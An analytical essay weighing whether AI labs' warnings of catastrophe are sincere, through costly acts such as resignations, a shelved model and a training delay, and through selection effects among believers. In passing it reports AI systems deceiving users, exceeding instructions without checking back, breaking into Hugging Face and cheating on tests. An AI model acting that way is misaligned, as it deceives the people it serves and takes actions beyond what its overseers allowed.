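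For any such act, it helps to ask what was given up, who bore the loss, and whether someone who did not believe the warning would have gained from the act anyway. Who bore the loss matters most for companies, because a chief executive who owns 2 percent of a lab bears $2 million of a decision that costs its shareholders $100 million, and gets most of the credit.

### Kokotajlo's equity and Coxon's

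Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from his governance job at OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that forbade them, for life, to criticise the company or acknowledge that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although his equity made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. Refusing left him free to criticise OpenAI, but an ordinary confidentiality agreement still barred him from revealing its secrets.

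In May 2024, after the terms became public, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He said that the clause should never have been in the documents and that it embarrassed him. Kokotajlo's refusal may therefore have cost him nothing in the end, but that barely weakens it as evidence, because what counts is the loss he expected when he refused. He had a written threat then, and no assurance that OpenAI wouldn't carry it out. He may have been betting that OpenAI would back down if the press found out, but that bet would have been reckless for someone who didn't care about the subject.

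Apart from belief in the danger, principle explains Kokotajlo's refusal better than a desire for fame does. He now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose scenarios get a lot of attention, but he could hardly have counted on that in April 2024. A secret lifetime ban on criticism, however, would offend many people who have never worried about AGI, and a few might refuse to sign it at any price. Still, his stated reason for leaving was about AGI, and the refusal is strong evidence that he meant it.

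Jacob Coxon gave up equity by resigning from Anthropic after four months. Employees have to stay for six months before their stock vests, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Coxon told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Axios noted that other researchers, particularly from Google, had resigned over safety after years of work, presumably keeping their shares.

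The warning accounted for only part of this loss. Someone who had already decided to leave after four months would have lost the shares even if he had posted nothing. The warning cost Coxon only what he could have gained by staying two more months, collecting the shares and posting the same message in November. Since Anthropic listed at more than a trillion dollars that month, that was probably a lot of money.

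Belief itself makes such shares a little easier to give up, as Spence's argument requires. A person who sees a 20 percent chance that everyone dies before the money can be spent should value it about 20 percent less than a colleague who sees no such chance. That difference is too small to distinguish believers from other people, so if giving up the shares does distinguish them, it is mainly because believers care more about warning others.

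Coxon still holds equity in OpenAI, where he worked before. If talk of extinction makes all AI companies look valuable, it may have raised the value of that stake. If it hurt only Anthropic, it may have helped OpenAI slightly, as a rival. Neither effect seems likely to have made up for the Anthropic shares, but outsiders don't know the size of either holding.

He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, which a person seeking revenge or a sensation would probably have left out. But he feared the pressure to race would make it cut corners later, and he thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people at Anthropic justify pushing ahead.

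### The three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it later named as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The company did not say what the information was.

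The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak attributed his firing to how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust.

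Being fired is a serious loss, but it is evidence of belief in the danger only if the person knowingly risked it. If the researchers are right, they were doing their jobs with reasonable care and had little reason to expect dismissal, so their dismissal is little evidence of how strongly they believed in the danger. If OpenAI is right that they broke clear policies, they may have risked their careers for the sake of safety, which would be better evidence of belief, or they may just have been careless.

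Their letter came after the dismissals, when they no longer had jobs at OpenAI to protect. It may have hurt their job prospects elsewhere, but it also gave them a more flattering explanation for their dismissals than OpenAI's.

### What leaving shows about the people who stay

Resignations are evidence of what the people who resign believe, but they are at best indirect evidence of what the labs' leaders believe, which is what critics of the labs mostly want to know.

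Coxon's best-known claim was that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone. Suppose his sacrifice convinces a listener that there is a 95 percent chance he is honestly reporting what he heard, and the listener thinks there is a 70 percent chance that he understood his colleagues correctly in four months. If these are independent, the chance that he is both honest and right is about 67 percent. If he had given up ten times as much money, the listener might have become certain of his honesty, but the chance that he was both honest and right would still have been at most 70 percent.

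If anything, Kokotajlo's resignation points the other way. He left because he thought OpenAI's leaders would not act responsibly. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported his estimate that, by August 2024, nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left the company within several months. Leaders who were terrified of AGI might have tried harder to keep them.

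But people who share a fear can disagree bitterly about what to do. A leader who thinks it's safest to reach AGI before a careless rival does will lose employees who think it's safer to slow down. So the departures are better evidence that OpenAI's leaders put speed ahead of what these employees wanted than that the leaders didn't believe in the danger.

### More than 1,100 signatures

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter about AI that automates AI research. It warned of "a real risk" that capabilities could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The letter eventually had 1,386 signatories, including OpenAI co-founders Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman.

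The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, so that governments and companies would have the option of using them later. It did not ask any company to slow down. Signing committed nobody to anything, and a person who expected the effort to fail could sign without giving anything up.

Signing the letter can still be risky for an employee whose bosses disagree with it. Anthropic's leaders didn't disagree, since Dario Amodei signed too. Chief scientists and co-founders at the labs also signed, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). A junior employee might even have felt some pressure to sign. Critics called the letter regulatory capture and virtue signalling, and asked why an industry that could stop its own work wanted Washington to stop it.

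The letter's answer to the last of these criticisms is that competition gives each company and country a strong reason not to slow down alone. This is sensible and fits the common-cause account, but a company with no intention of slowing down would say the same thing.

Some signatories also wrote comments, which were optional. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and wrote that people must coordinate to slow down to survive. An employee who only wanted to please a boss could have signed without commenting. The letter is weak evidence about any one signatory, but it shows that alarm in the labs was common enough by that summer for more than a thousand people to sign it.

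### The model OpenAI didn't release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

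Shelving a finished model wastes the work and computing that went into it, and in this case OpenAI's investors bore the loss, though it may not have been large. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before. Customers had plenty of new models to buy, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

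A company with no fear of extinction would also have had good reason to shelve this model. Businesses were supposed to trust GPT-6.1 Astra to handle tasks without human help, and a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is bad at that. It might also delete a customer's files or break into someone's computer, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only two months earlier. The decision shows that OpenAI's leaders took some kinds of misbehaviour seriously enough to cancel a product, but it doesn't show that they feared extinction.

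The way the news came out is slightly better evidence that OpenAI was sincere. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the cancellation first, and OpenAI confirmed it later that day. A company that wanted to advertise its caution would more likely have announced the cancellation itself, though companies do sometimes leak good news.

OpenAI had also paused model training in July, according to Axios. Altman said that the Hugging Face break-in had forced the pause and was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". This pause too has an ordinary explanation, since any company whose software has just attacked another company would want to find out why.

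### Six weeks at Anthropic

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay dated 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and described several voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken "as a demonstration of our belief in these principles". One was to delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

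He called the six-week delay very substantial, because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, considers it helpful but small. The AI Futures Project's model of AI progress implies that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The estimate is much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic put off one training run while the rest of its research continued.

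Both men could be right, because one is measuring what Anthropic gives up to send the signal, and the other's estimate of 2 to 3 days measures how much the delay helps everyone else. If Anthropic's next product comes out six weeks late, the company could lose customers to OpenAI even though the world gains only a few days. However, the same calculation suggests that the delay hardly slows Anthropic's long-term progress, so Anthropic is probably giving up less than "six weeks behind in a close race" implies. Outsiders also can't check whether Anthropic would have been ready to start in November.

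Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Lifland estimates that keeping this up through the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The delay can exceed 14 days because the wait recurs with each new model, but it is shorter than the sum of the waits because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

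The mathematician Olle Häggström was harsher. He had compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50. After the second essay, Häggström (2026) changed the proposed speed from 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, and he thinks the driver needs to stop the car.

Other steps may have required a bigger sacrifice. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley points out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities work to alignment and safety. Skilled researchers are scarce and expensive, and a lab that moves them gives up what they would have built. But safety researchers can also make a product more reliable, so a company might move them for commercial reasons.

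Someone who didn't believe in the danger could have had several reasons to announce a delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic faced mounting criticism from the AI safety community, once its closest ally. Investors might like the delay too. When Peck asked investors about doom, Mark Malek pointed instead to CrowdStrike, a security company that lost a sizable part of its market value after releasing a flawed update. Taking six weeks to improve security addresses the risk that worries investors like Malek.

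Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The rise added about $190 billion to the company's value, so it is hard to call the delay a sacrifice by its shareholders. But the delay may not have caused the rise. A Korean market report by 정 (2026), *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, mentions bargain hunters, since the shares had dipped below their offer price the week before. AI stocks were also up generally that day, with Alphabet, Google's parent company, gaining 7.4 percent. And Anthropic could not have known how investors would react when it announced the delay.

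A more basic problem with treating Anthropic's restraint as a sacrifice that shows its sincerity is that Amodei says restraint benefits the company. His strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top", is to adopt responsible practices and let market forces push rivals to copy them. He tells recruits who joined because of some good practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in it. He thinks customers and the press can have a similar effect. If he is right, a cynical company would adopt responsible practices too, because they attract talented people, so the better the strategy works, the weaker each practice is as evidence of Anthropic's motives.

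Amodei also writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead. These decisions would be better signals than the delay if outsiders could verify how much Anthropic gave up each time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a related complaint to Fortune (2026) about an earlier round of slowdowns, saying he wanted predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

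### Asking for rules that bind everyone

A lab that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, but a law can slow every lab at once. A lab therefore gives up much less by calling for legislation than by slowing down alone, and it may profit from doing so.

In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, provided the other leading labs took part. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who did not think it was a genuine call to slow down. Critics had some reason for doubt. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, points out that within the same fortnight both companies published warnings, released their most powerful models yet, gave away developer tools to attract users and filed confidential papers for share sales.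 A lab gives up nothing by making such an offer until the other labs accept, so the offer is weak evidence that the lab is frightened, though a frightened lab in a race ought to make it too.

Amodei's proposals became more specific that autumn. In September's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress and acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation had brought accusations of hype and regulatory capture. His November essay asked for laws requiring companies to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit to outside testing and give evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Under his plan, the government could block the training or release of unacceptably risky models, and labs would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. David Sacks called the plan regulatory capture,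 the same charge he had made against Anthropic a year earlier.

Whether the charge is fair depends on the provision. Risk assessments, testing and evaluators cost roughly the same for a large lab as for a small one. If they came to $20 million a year, they would take 0.1% of the budget of a lab that spends $20 billion, but 10% of the budget of one that spends $200 million. These provisions could well protect Anthropic from new competitors.

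The waiting period is different because it mainly restrains whoever has the best model. A company whose newest model is no better than those already in use would have little reason to wait, so it could catch up while the leader waited. Anthropic was at or near the front in November 2026, so the rule it proposed would hurt it more than most of its rivals. But all the leaders would also spend less on racing one another, and Sacks had this benefit in mind when he accused the labs of wanting a cartel.

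Proposing a law also requires little sacrifice if the law has no chance of passing. Republicans in Congress had done little to regulate AI, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that this could change when Democrats took control of both chambers in January, though the White House might resist. If the chance of such a law rose from 2 percent to 20 percent, the expected sacrifice from supporting it would rise tenfold. Amodei's proposal will be a better test of what he is willing to give up once there is a bill he publicly supports and lobbyists are arguing over its wording.

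### SB 1047

California considered such a bill in 2024, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them over catastrophes such as mass deaths or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. The bill would also have protected employees who reported dangers. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic were all likely to train models that it covered.

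In 2023, Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should consider licensing the most capable models. But in August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047. In a letter to Wiener, it argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that rules about national security should come from the federal government. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it was based, and that OpenAI had not criticised any provision.

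According to Goldman, Kokotajlo and William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, wrote that OpenAI's complaints about the bill did not seem to be in good faith. They had a strong case, because a company that wants federal rules could still prefer state rules to none, and Congress was nowhere near passing federal ones. But people who sincerely fear AGI can oppose a bill they think is badly designed. OpenAI's opposition is fairly good evidence that it valued its freedom of action more than this protection against catastrophe, but weaker evidence that Altman did not believe in the danger.

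In July Anthropic said it would support the bill if Wiener changed it. It objected to creating a new state agency, and it wanted the state to punish companies mainly for actual harm rather than for inadequate precautions. Wiener accepted many of these changes. On 21 August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, though he was not certain.

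Anthropic supported a law that would have bound it, when most of the industry was opposed, so it probably lost some goodwill. But it had first helped to make the law less burdensome. The change in enforcement is awkward for a company that warns of extinction, because nobody could sue afterward. Anthropic argued that the threat of lawsuits over smaller disasters would make companies careful, which is reasonable if the smaller disasters come first.

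Elon Musk supported the bill too, and it would probably have covered his company xAI. He said it was a tough call and that he had favoured regulating AI for over 20 years. He was also suing OpenAI at the time and may have enjoyed taking the other side. The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security.

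A year later California passed SB 53, a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it, noting that it would formalise practices that Anthropic and several other labs already followed. Anthropic therefore gave up almost nothing by supporting it. In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the laws Anthropic had backed so far were no longer enough.

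### The acts compared

Researchers can also compare warnings across companies, dates and market reactions, whether or not anyone gave anything up. In the table, "a sceptic" means someone who did not believe the warning.

| Act | What it cost, and who paid | What a sceptic could have gained | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo refuses to sign, 2024 | Risked about 85 percent of his family's net worth | Attention, with no guarantee of it | He cared a great deal about being free to criticise OpenAI |
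| Coxon resigns, September 2026 | His own Anthropic shares, two months before they vested | Fame, perhaps a small gain on his OpenAI equity | He probably believes his warning; less about his bosses |
| OpenAI dismisses three researchers, October 2026 | Their jobs, perhaps without expecting it | A flattering reason for losing a job | Little about belief until the facts are clear |
| Employees sign the letter, July 2026 | Almost nothing where the bosses signed too | Approval from colleagues | Alarm was widespread in the labs |
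| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | One model's development; investors paid | Avoided selling an unreliable product | OpenAI takes some misbehaviour seriously |
| Anthropic delays training, November 2026 | At least six weeks on one model; investors paid, if anyone did | Better security, recruits, goodwill | Some willingness to slow down alone, by a little |
| Amodei proposes federal rules, November 2026 | Nothing unless they pass; then every frontier lab pays | Burdens on smaller rivals, a cheaper race | More once there is a bill to fight over |
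| Anthropic gives SB 1047 qualified support, August 2024 | Some goodwill in the industry, and future compliance | A reputation for responsibility, a milder bill | It would accept some binding rules |
| OpenAI opposes SB 1047, August 2024 | Some credibility | Fewer constraints | It put its freedom ahead of this bill's protections |

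## How far should warnings from people selected for this belief change a listener's estimate?

Musk, Altman and Amodei are rivals, yet all three have said that AGI could end in disaster. Even if every founder who has warned of catastrophe meant it, their agreement is much weaker evidence of danger than it might seem to someone new to the subject, because people who don't believe in AGI's power rarely start companies to build it.

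### Two imaginary worlds

Two hypothetical worlds have 10,000 technologists each. AGI would be dangerous in one world and harmless in the other, but nobody can tell yet which world they are in. In both, 100 technologists come to believe that AGI will be enormously powerful and could cause a catastrophe. Their belief comes from books, friends and temperament, so the number is the same in both worlds. Each believer has a one-in-ten chance of founding a lab, and nobody else founds one.

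Suppose a journalist interviews ten founders, and all ten were certain to warn of catastrophe whether or not AGI is dangerous. Their warnings then have a likelihood ratio of 1, so a listener who thought there was a 10 percent chance that AGI is dangerous should keep that estimate.

A listener who ignored how founders are selected could greatly overestimate the danger. Suppose they treated the ten founders as independent experts, each twice as likely to warn in the dangerous world as in the harmless one. Ten warnings would then multiply the odds of danger by 2^10, or 1,024, and raise the listener's estimate from 10 percent to 99 percent.

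It is too harsh to assume that belief has nothing to do with the truth. A real danger would probably leave some traces, perhaps in the behaviour of early models, and those traces would persuade people. So let 300 technologists become believers in the dangerous world, and still only 100 in the harmless one. The founders continue to agree unanimously in both worlds, so their agreement still says nothing about which world it is. The useful information is how many technologists believe, and a journalist who talks only to founders can't find that out. (Counting labs would help in principle, but the number of real labs depends heavily on who can afford the chips.)

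The rule that only believers found labs is also too strict, since Mark Zuckerberg has set one up without warning of extinction. If each non-believer has a one-in-10,000 chance of founding a lab, a randomly chosen founder is a believer about 91 percent of the time in the harmless world and 97 percent in the dangerous one. The table shows how much different discoveries should change the estimate of a listener who started at 10 percent.

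| What the listener learns | Probability if AGI is harmless | Probability if AGI is dangerous | Likelihood ratio | New estimate of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten out of ten founders warn, and only believers found labs | 100% | 100% | 1 | 10% |
| Ten out of ten founders warn, and a few non-believers found labs too | 39% | 73% | 1.9 | 17% |
| Six out of 200 randomly chosen technologists are believers | 1.2% | 16% | 14 | 61% |

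With these numbers, six believers among 200 randomly chosen people are much better evidence than ten out of ten founders. Surveys of AI researchers are closer to a random sample than any list of chief executives, although the researchers could choose whether to reply.

### Philosophers who study God

The PhilPapers surveys, which ask professional philosophers whether God exists, provide figures for a similar case. *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (De Cruz 2018) reports that 72.3 percent of specialists in the philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards theism in the 2009 survey, compared with 11.6 percent of other philosophers. Only 47 specialists took part, but the gap was still there in 2020, when 69.5 percent of specialists accepted or leaned towards theism and about 67 percent of all the philosophers surveyed accepted or leaned towards atheism, according to *Does It Matter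 What Philosophers Think?*

Pearce, in *Philosophy 101 (philpapers induced) #8*, quotes Adriano Mannino on two possible explanations for specialists' belief in God. Specialists may believe because they know the arguments best and the arguments are good, or they may have taken up the subject because they already believed.

Helen De Cruz's survey of 139 philosophers of religion mostly supports the latter. It included 85 theists, 11 of whom had once been atheists or agnostics, and 33 atheists and agnostics, 12 of whom had once been believers. So about 86 of these 118 people started out as believers, and 85 were believers when surveyed. Studying the arguments seems to have barely changed the number of believers. About 44 percent of everyone surveyed gave their religious upbringing or identity as a reason for choosing the field.

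The respondents were volunteers from a mailing list and some blogs. The survey also missed anyone who lost their faith and then left the field, so the arguments may have turned more people away from theism than it shows. Still, the believers generally seem to have believed before they specialized, so their majority among specialists is poor evidence that God exists, though it isn't evidence that God doesn't exist.

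De Cruz does not think philosophers have to give up a belief just because it drew them into the field. She is more troubled that most of them have seriously considered only Christian theism and scientific naturalism. She compares them to someone who carefully picks the best of three answers to a puzzle, then finds that the book had 30 answers and some pages were missing. People who believe in AGI's power may have a similar problem, because they have thought a great deal about paradise and extinction and probably less about an AGI that is useful but expensive and falls a little short of expectations.

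### Who is left after five arguments

People can also sort themselves by belief after they enter a field. Noosphere89 (2025), in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, quotes the economist Philip Trammell on how this can happen when people hear the case for a surprising claim in stages. Those who find the opening argument weak drop out, and only the others stay for the next one.

Suppose 1,000 people start hearing a case made up of five arguments. At each argument, 70 percent of listeners accept it and the rest stop listening. About 240 people hear the last argument and 168 accept it. So 70 percent of those who heard the whole case believe it, compared with 17 percent of those who started. The believers will also notice that every sceptic rejected an argument that most listeners accept, which makes the sceptics look unreasonable. All of this would happen whether or not the conclusion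 was true.

Field found a similar pattern among AI experts, with the least concerned being the least familiar with ideas such as instrumental convergence. Only 21 percent of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AIs with different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, including their own survival. It is unclear whether the knowledge or the worry came first.

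In a comment on Noosphere89's post, Raemon suggests judging whether the believers are right by reading what their critics say. Raemon became more worried about AI over about four years, partly because the critics' replies didn't seem to understand or address the main points. Reading the critics is a better test than counting how many people hold each view, although Raemon's judgment is also subject to selection, since Raemon was one of the people who kept reading.

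### What lab leaders can see

A listener should still give lab leaders' warnings some weight, because they see models that the public has not seen and are among the first to know if one starts deceiving its testers.

Changes in what a leader says are therefore more informative than the leader's usual opinion. Selection can explain why someone who founded a lab in 2015 believed in AGI's power that year, but not why the same person became more frightened in 2026. A founder who has put the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent for ten years has told listeners little since the first time, while one who goes from 5 percent to 20 after testing a new model may have learned something. Incentives can change too, as they did for Altman, so even a sudden change doesn't prove that a leader has learned something new about the risk.

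Leaders also give some reasons that others can check, such as Anthropic's admissions about its models' break-ins and OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack, which METR investigated. Reports like these deserve more weight than a founder's p(doom), which nobody can show to be wrong.

### A good record on a different question

The believers also made predictions about AI progress, many of which have held up well. In his 2011 interview, Shane Legg gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2028. That year has not arrived yet, but the much later dates in AI Impacts' surveys have moved towards it. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months and nearly all of it within a year. That was probably too soon for most companies, but by October 2026 Anthropic was telling investors that its models wrote a large and growing share of its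 code.

People with less reason to be excited about AI have sometimes predicted its progress less accurately. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters said 2.3 percent on average and AI experts said 8.6 percent. An AI reached that standard in July 2025.

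Earlier believers made predictions that turned out to be wrong. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Who gets quoted today also depends partly on luck. Many people bet their careers on one approach to AI or another, and those who bet on the approach that worked now run the labs.

Even so, the believers' record of predictions is good enough to raise a listener's estimate of AGI's power. Suppose a listener gives AGI a 30 percent chance of coming soon and a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, for an overall risk of 3 percent. The listener then decides that the believers' successful predictions are five times as likely if AGI is near as if it is not. The chance of AGI soon rises to 68 percent, and the overall risk more than doubles to nearly 7 percent, even though the listener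 still puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent if AGI comes soon.

The same record is much weaker evidence of what AGI would do, because people with very different expectations of it share that record. Ray Kurzweil has long predicted human-level AI by 2029 and mostly looks forward to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky also expected AI to become extremely powerful, but he thinks it will kill everyone. Legg's estimate of the danger ranged from 5 to 50 percent. The rapid progress of the last few years is consistent with all three views, so it can't show which is right about the danger.

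Some predictions were about danger rather than speed. Labs now have models that cheat on tests, and Yudkowsky's example of the smiling faces and the cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* both suggested that AI might behave in much this way. That is a reason to take the people who made these predictions more seriously. But cheating on a test is very different from killing everybody, and nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction.

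*Red teaming existential risk from AI* takes two more reasons for caution from Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting: experts consistently overestimate the risks from their own field, and forecasts quickly become less accurate as they reach further into the future. The first is a reason to lower a founder's estimate somewhat. The second is a reason to be unsure, and it applies equally to someone who promises that AI will be safe.

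The figures may also depend on how people are asked to express them. A commenter on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, which introduced the 2022 tournament, noted that the public's estimates of extinction risk were six orders of magnitude lower when given as odds instead of percentages, the difference between 5 percent and one in 20 million. The commenter wondered whether experts' estimates would shift in the same way. If they shifted even a hundredth as much, the difference between a founder's estimate of 10 percent and one of 20 percent would hardly matter.

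### Listening only to people with nothing to gain

A listener who ignores executives and trusts only people without a financial stake in AI corrects for financial motives, but not for selection for belief in AGI's power.

Some people without a stake are likely to be unusually alarmed. Someone who puts the danger at one in a thousand is unlikely to take a low-paid job at a nonprofit that exists to prevent it. Former lab employees who speak out often left because they were worried, while their contented colleagues stayed.

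Universities may have a smaller share of believers than the field as a whole, because AI labs hire them away. Suppose 40 out of 100 academic researchers believe in AGI's power, and the labs hire 30 of the believers and nobody else. Only 10 of the 70 researchers left at universities, or 14 percent, are believers. A journalist who interviews only these independent academics will conclude that few experts believe in AGI's power, while one who interviews only the lab researchers will conclude that they all do. Finding the true figure of 40 percent requires counting both groups.

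*Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* makes the same argument about philosophers in general. Religious students may avoid a subject that seems hostile to religion, so the atheist majority could also partly result from who enters the profession. The essay's author is a theist and has an obvious reason to like this conclusion, but the argument is still good.

Superforecasters may be the closest thing to neutral judges, since they earned the title for reasons unrelated to their opinions of AI. But they thought the Olympiad result was very unlikely. Impartial judges don't help much if they don't know what is happening in AI, and many of the people who do know work for the labs. Ignoring everyone with a stake would avoid some bias but discard a lot of information. A listener would probably do better to hear from the executives, the people who quit and the academics who never joined, while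 keeping in mind how each group was selected.

### Distrusting the witness

A lab's financial interest is a reason to give its warnings less weight, but not to think they are false.

Suppose a lab would warn of catastrophe 90 percent of the time whether or not AGI was dangerous, because warnings are good for business. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so a listener who put the probability of danger at 10 percent before the warning should keep it there. Many people mistakenly lower their estimate, but a business motive for warning isn't evidence that AGI is safe. Smoke alarm companies have every reason to talk about house fires, and that isn't evidence that fires are rare.

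A lab's warning should lower a listener's estimate of the danger only if the lab is more likely to warn when AGI is harmless than when it is dangerous. This is possible, because a lab with a harmless product could safely boast about how dangerous it was, while one with a dangerous product might keep quiet for fear of regulators, as the tobacco companies did. But even on the cynical assumption that labs warn 90 percent of the time if AGI is harmless and 60 percent if it is dangerous, a warning would reduce the listener's estimate only from 10 percent to about 7.

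All of these calculations treat the warning as testimony, where the listener has only the speaker's word for it. When Evan Hubinger says that the risk is above 10 percent, it matters who he is and where he works. But a listener can judge an argument without relying on the speaker. Anthropic's founders had a company to promote when they compared human supervisors to chess novices, but that doesn't make the comparison any better or worse. Someone who rejects it should be able to say where it goes wrong. One possible objection is that checking a move is often easier than finding one.

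A founder's beliefs can still affect which arguments a listener hears. If there are ten good reasons to fear AGI and ten good reasons not to, a frightened founder may sincerely present only the ten reasons to fear it. A listener who checked those ten would find each one sound and still end up too worried. Reading the arguments on the other side would correct this.

Facts about unreleased models are harder to check because the public can't look inside a lab. The access that Amodei has proposed for outside evaluators would at least let someone other than the lab check them.
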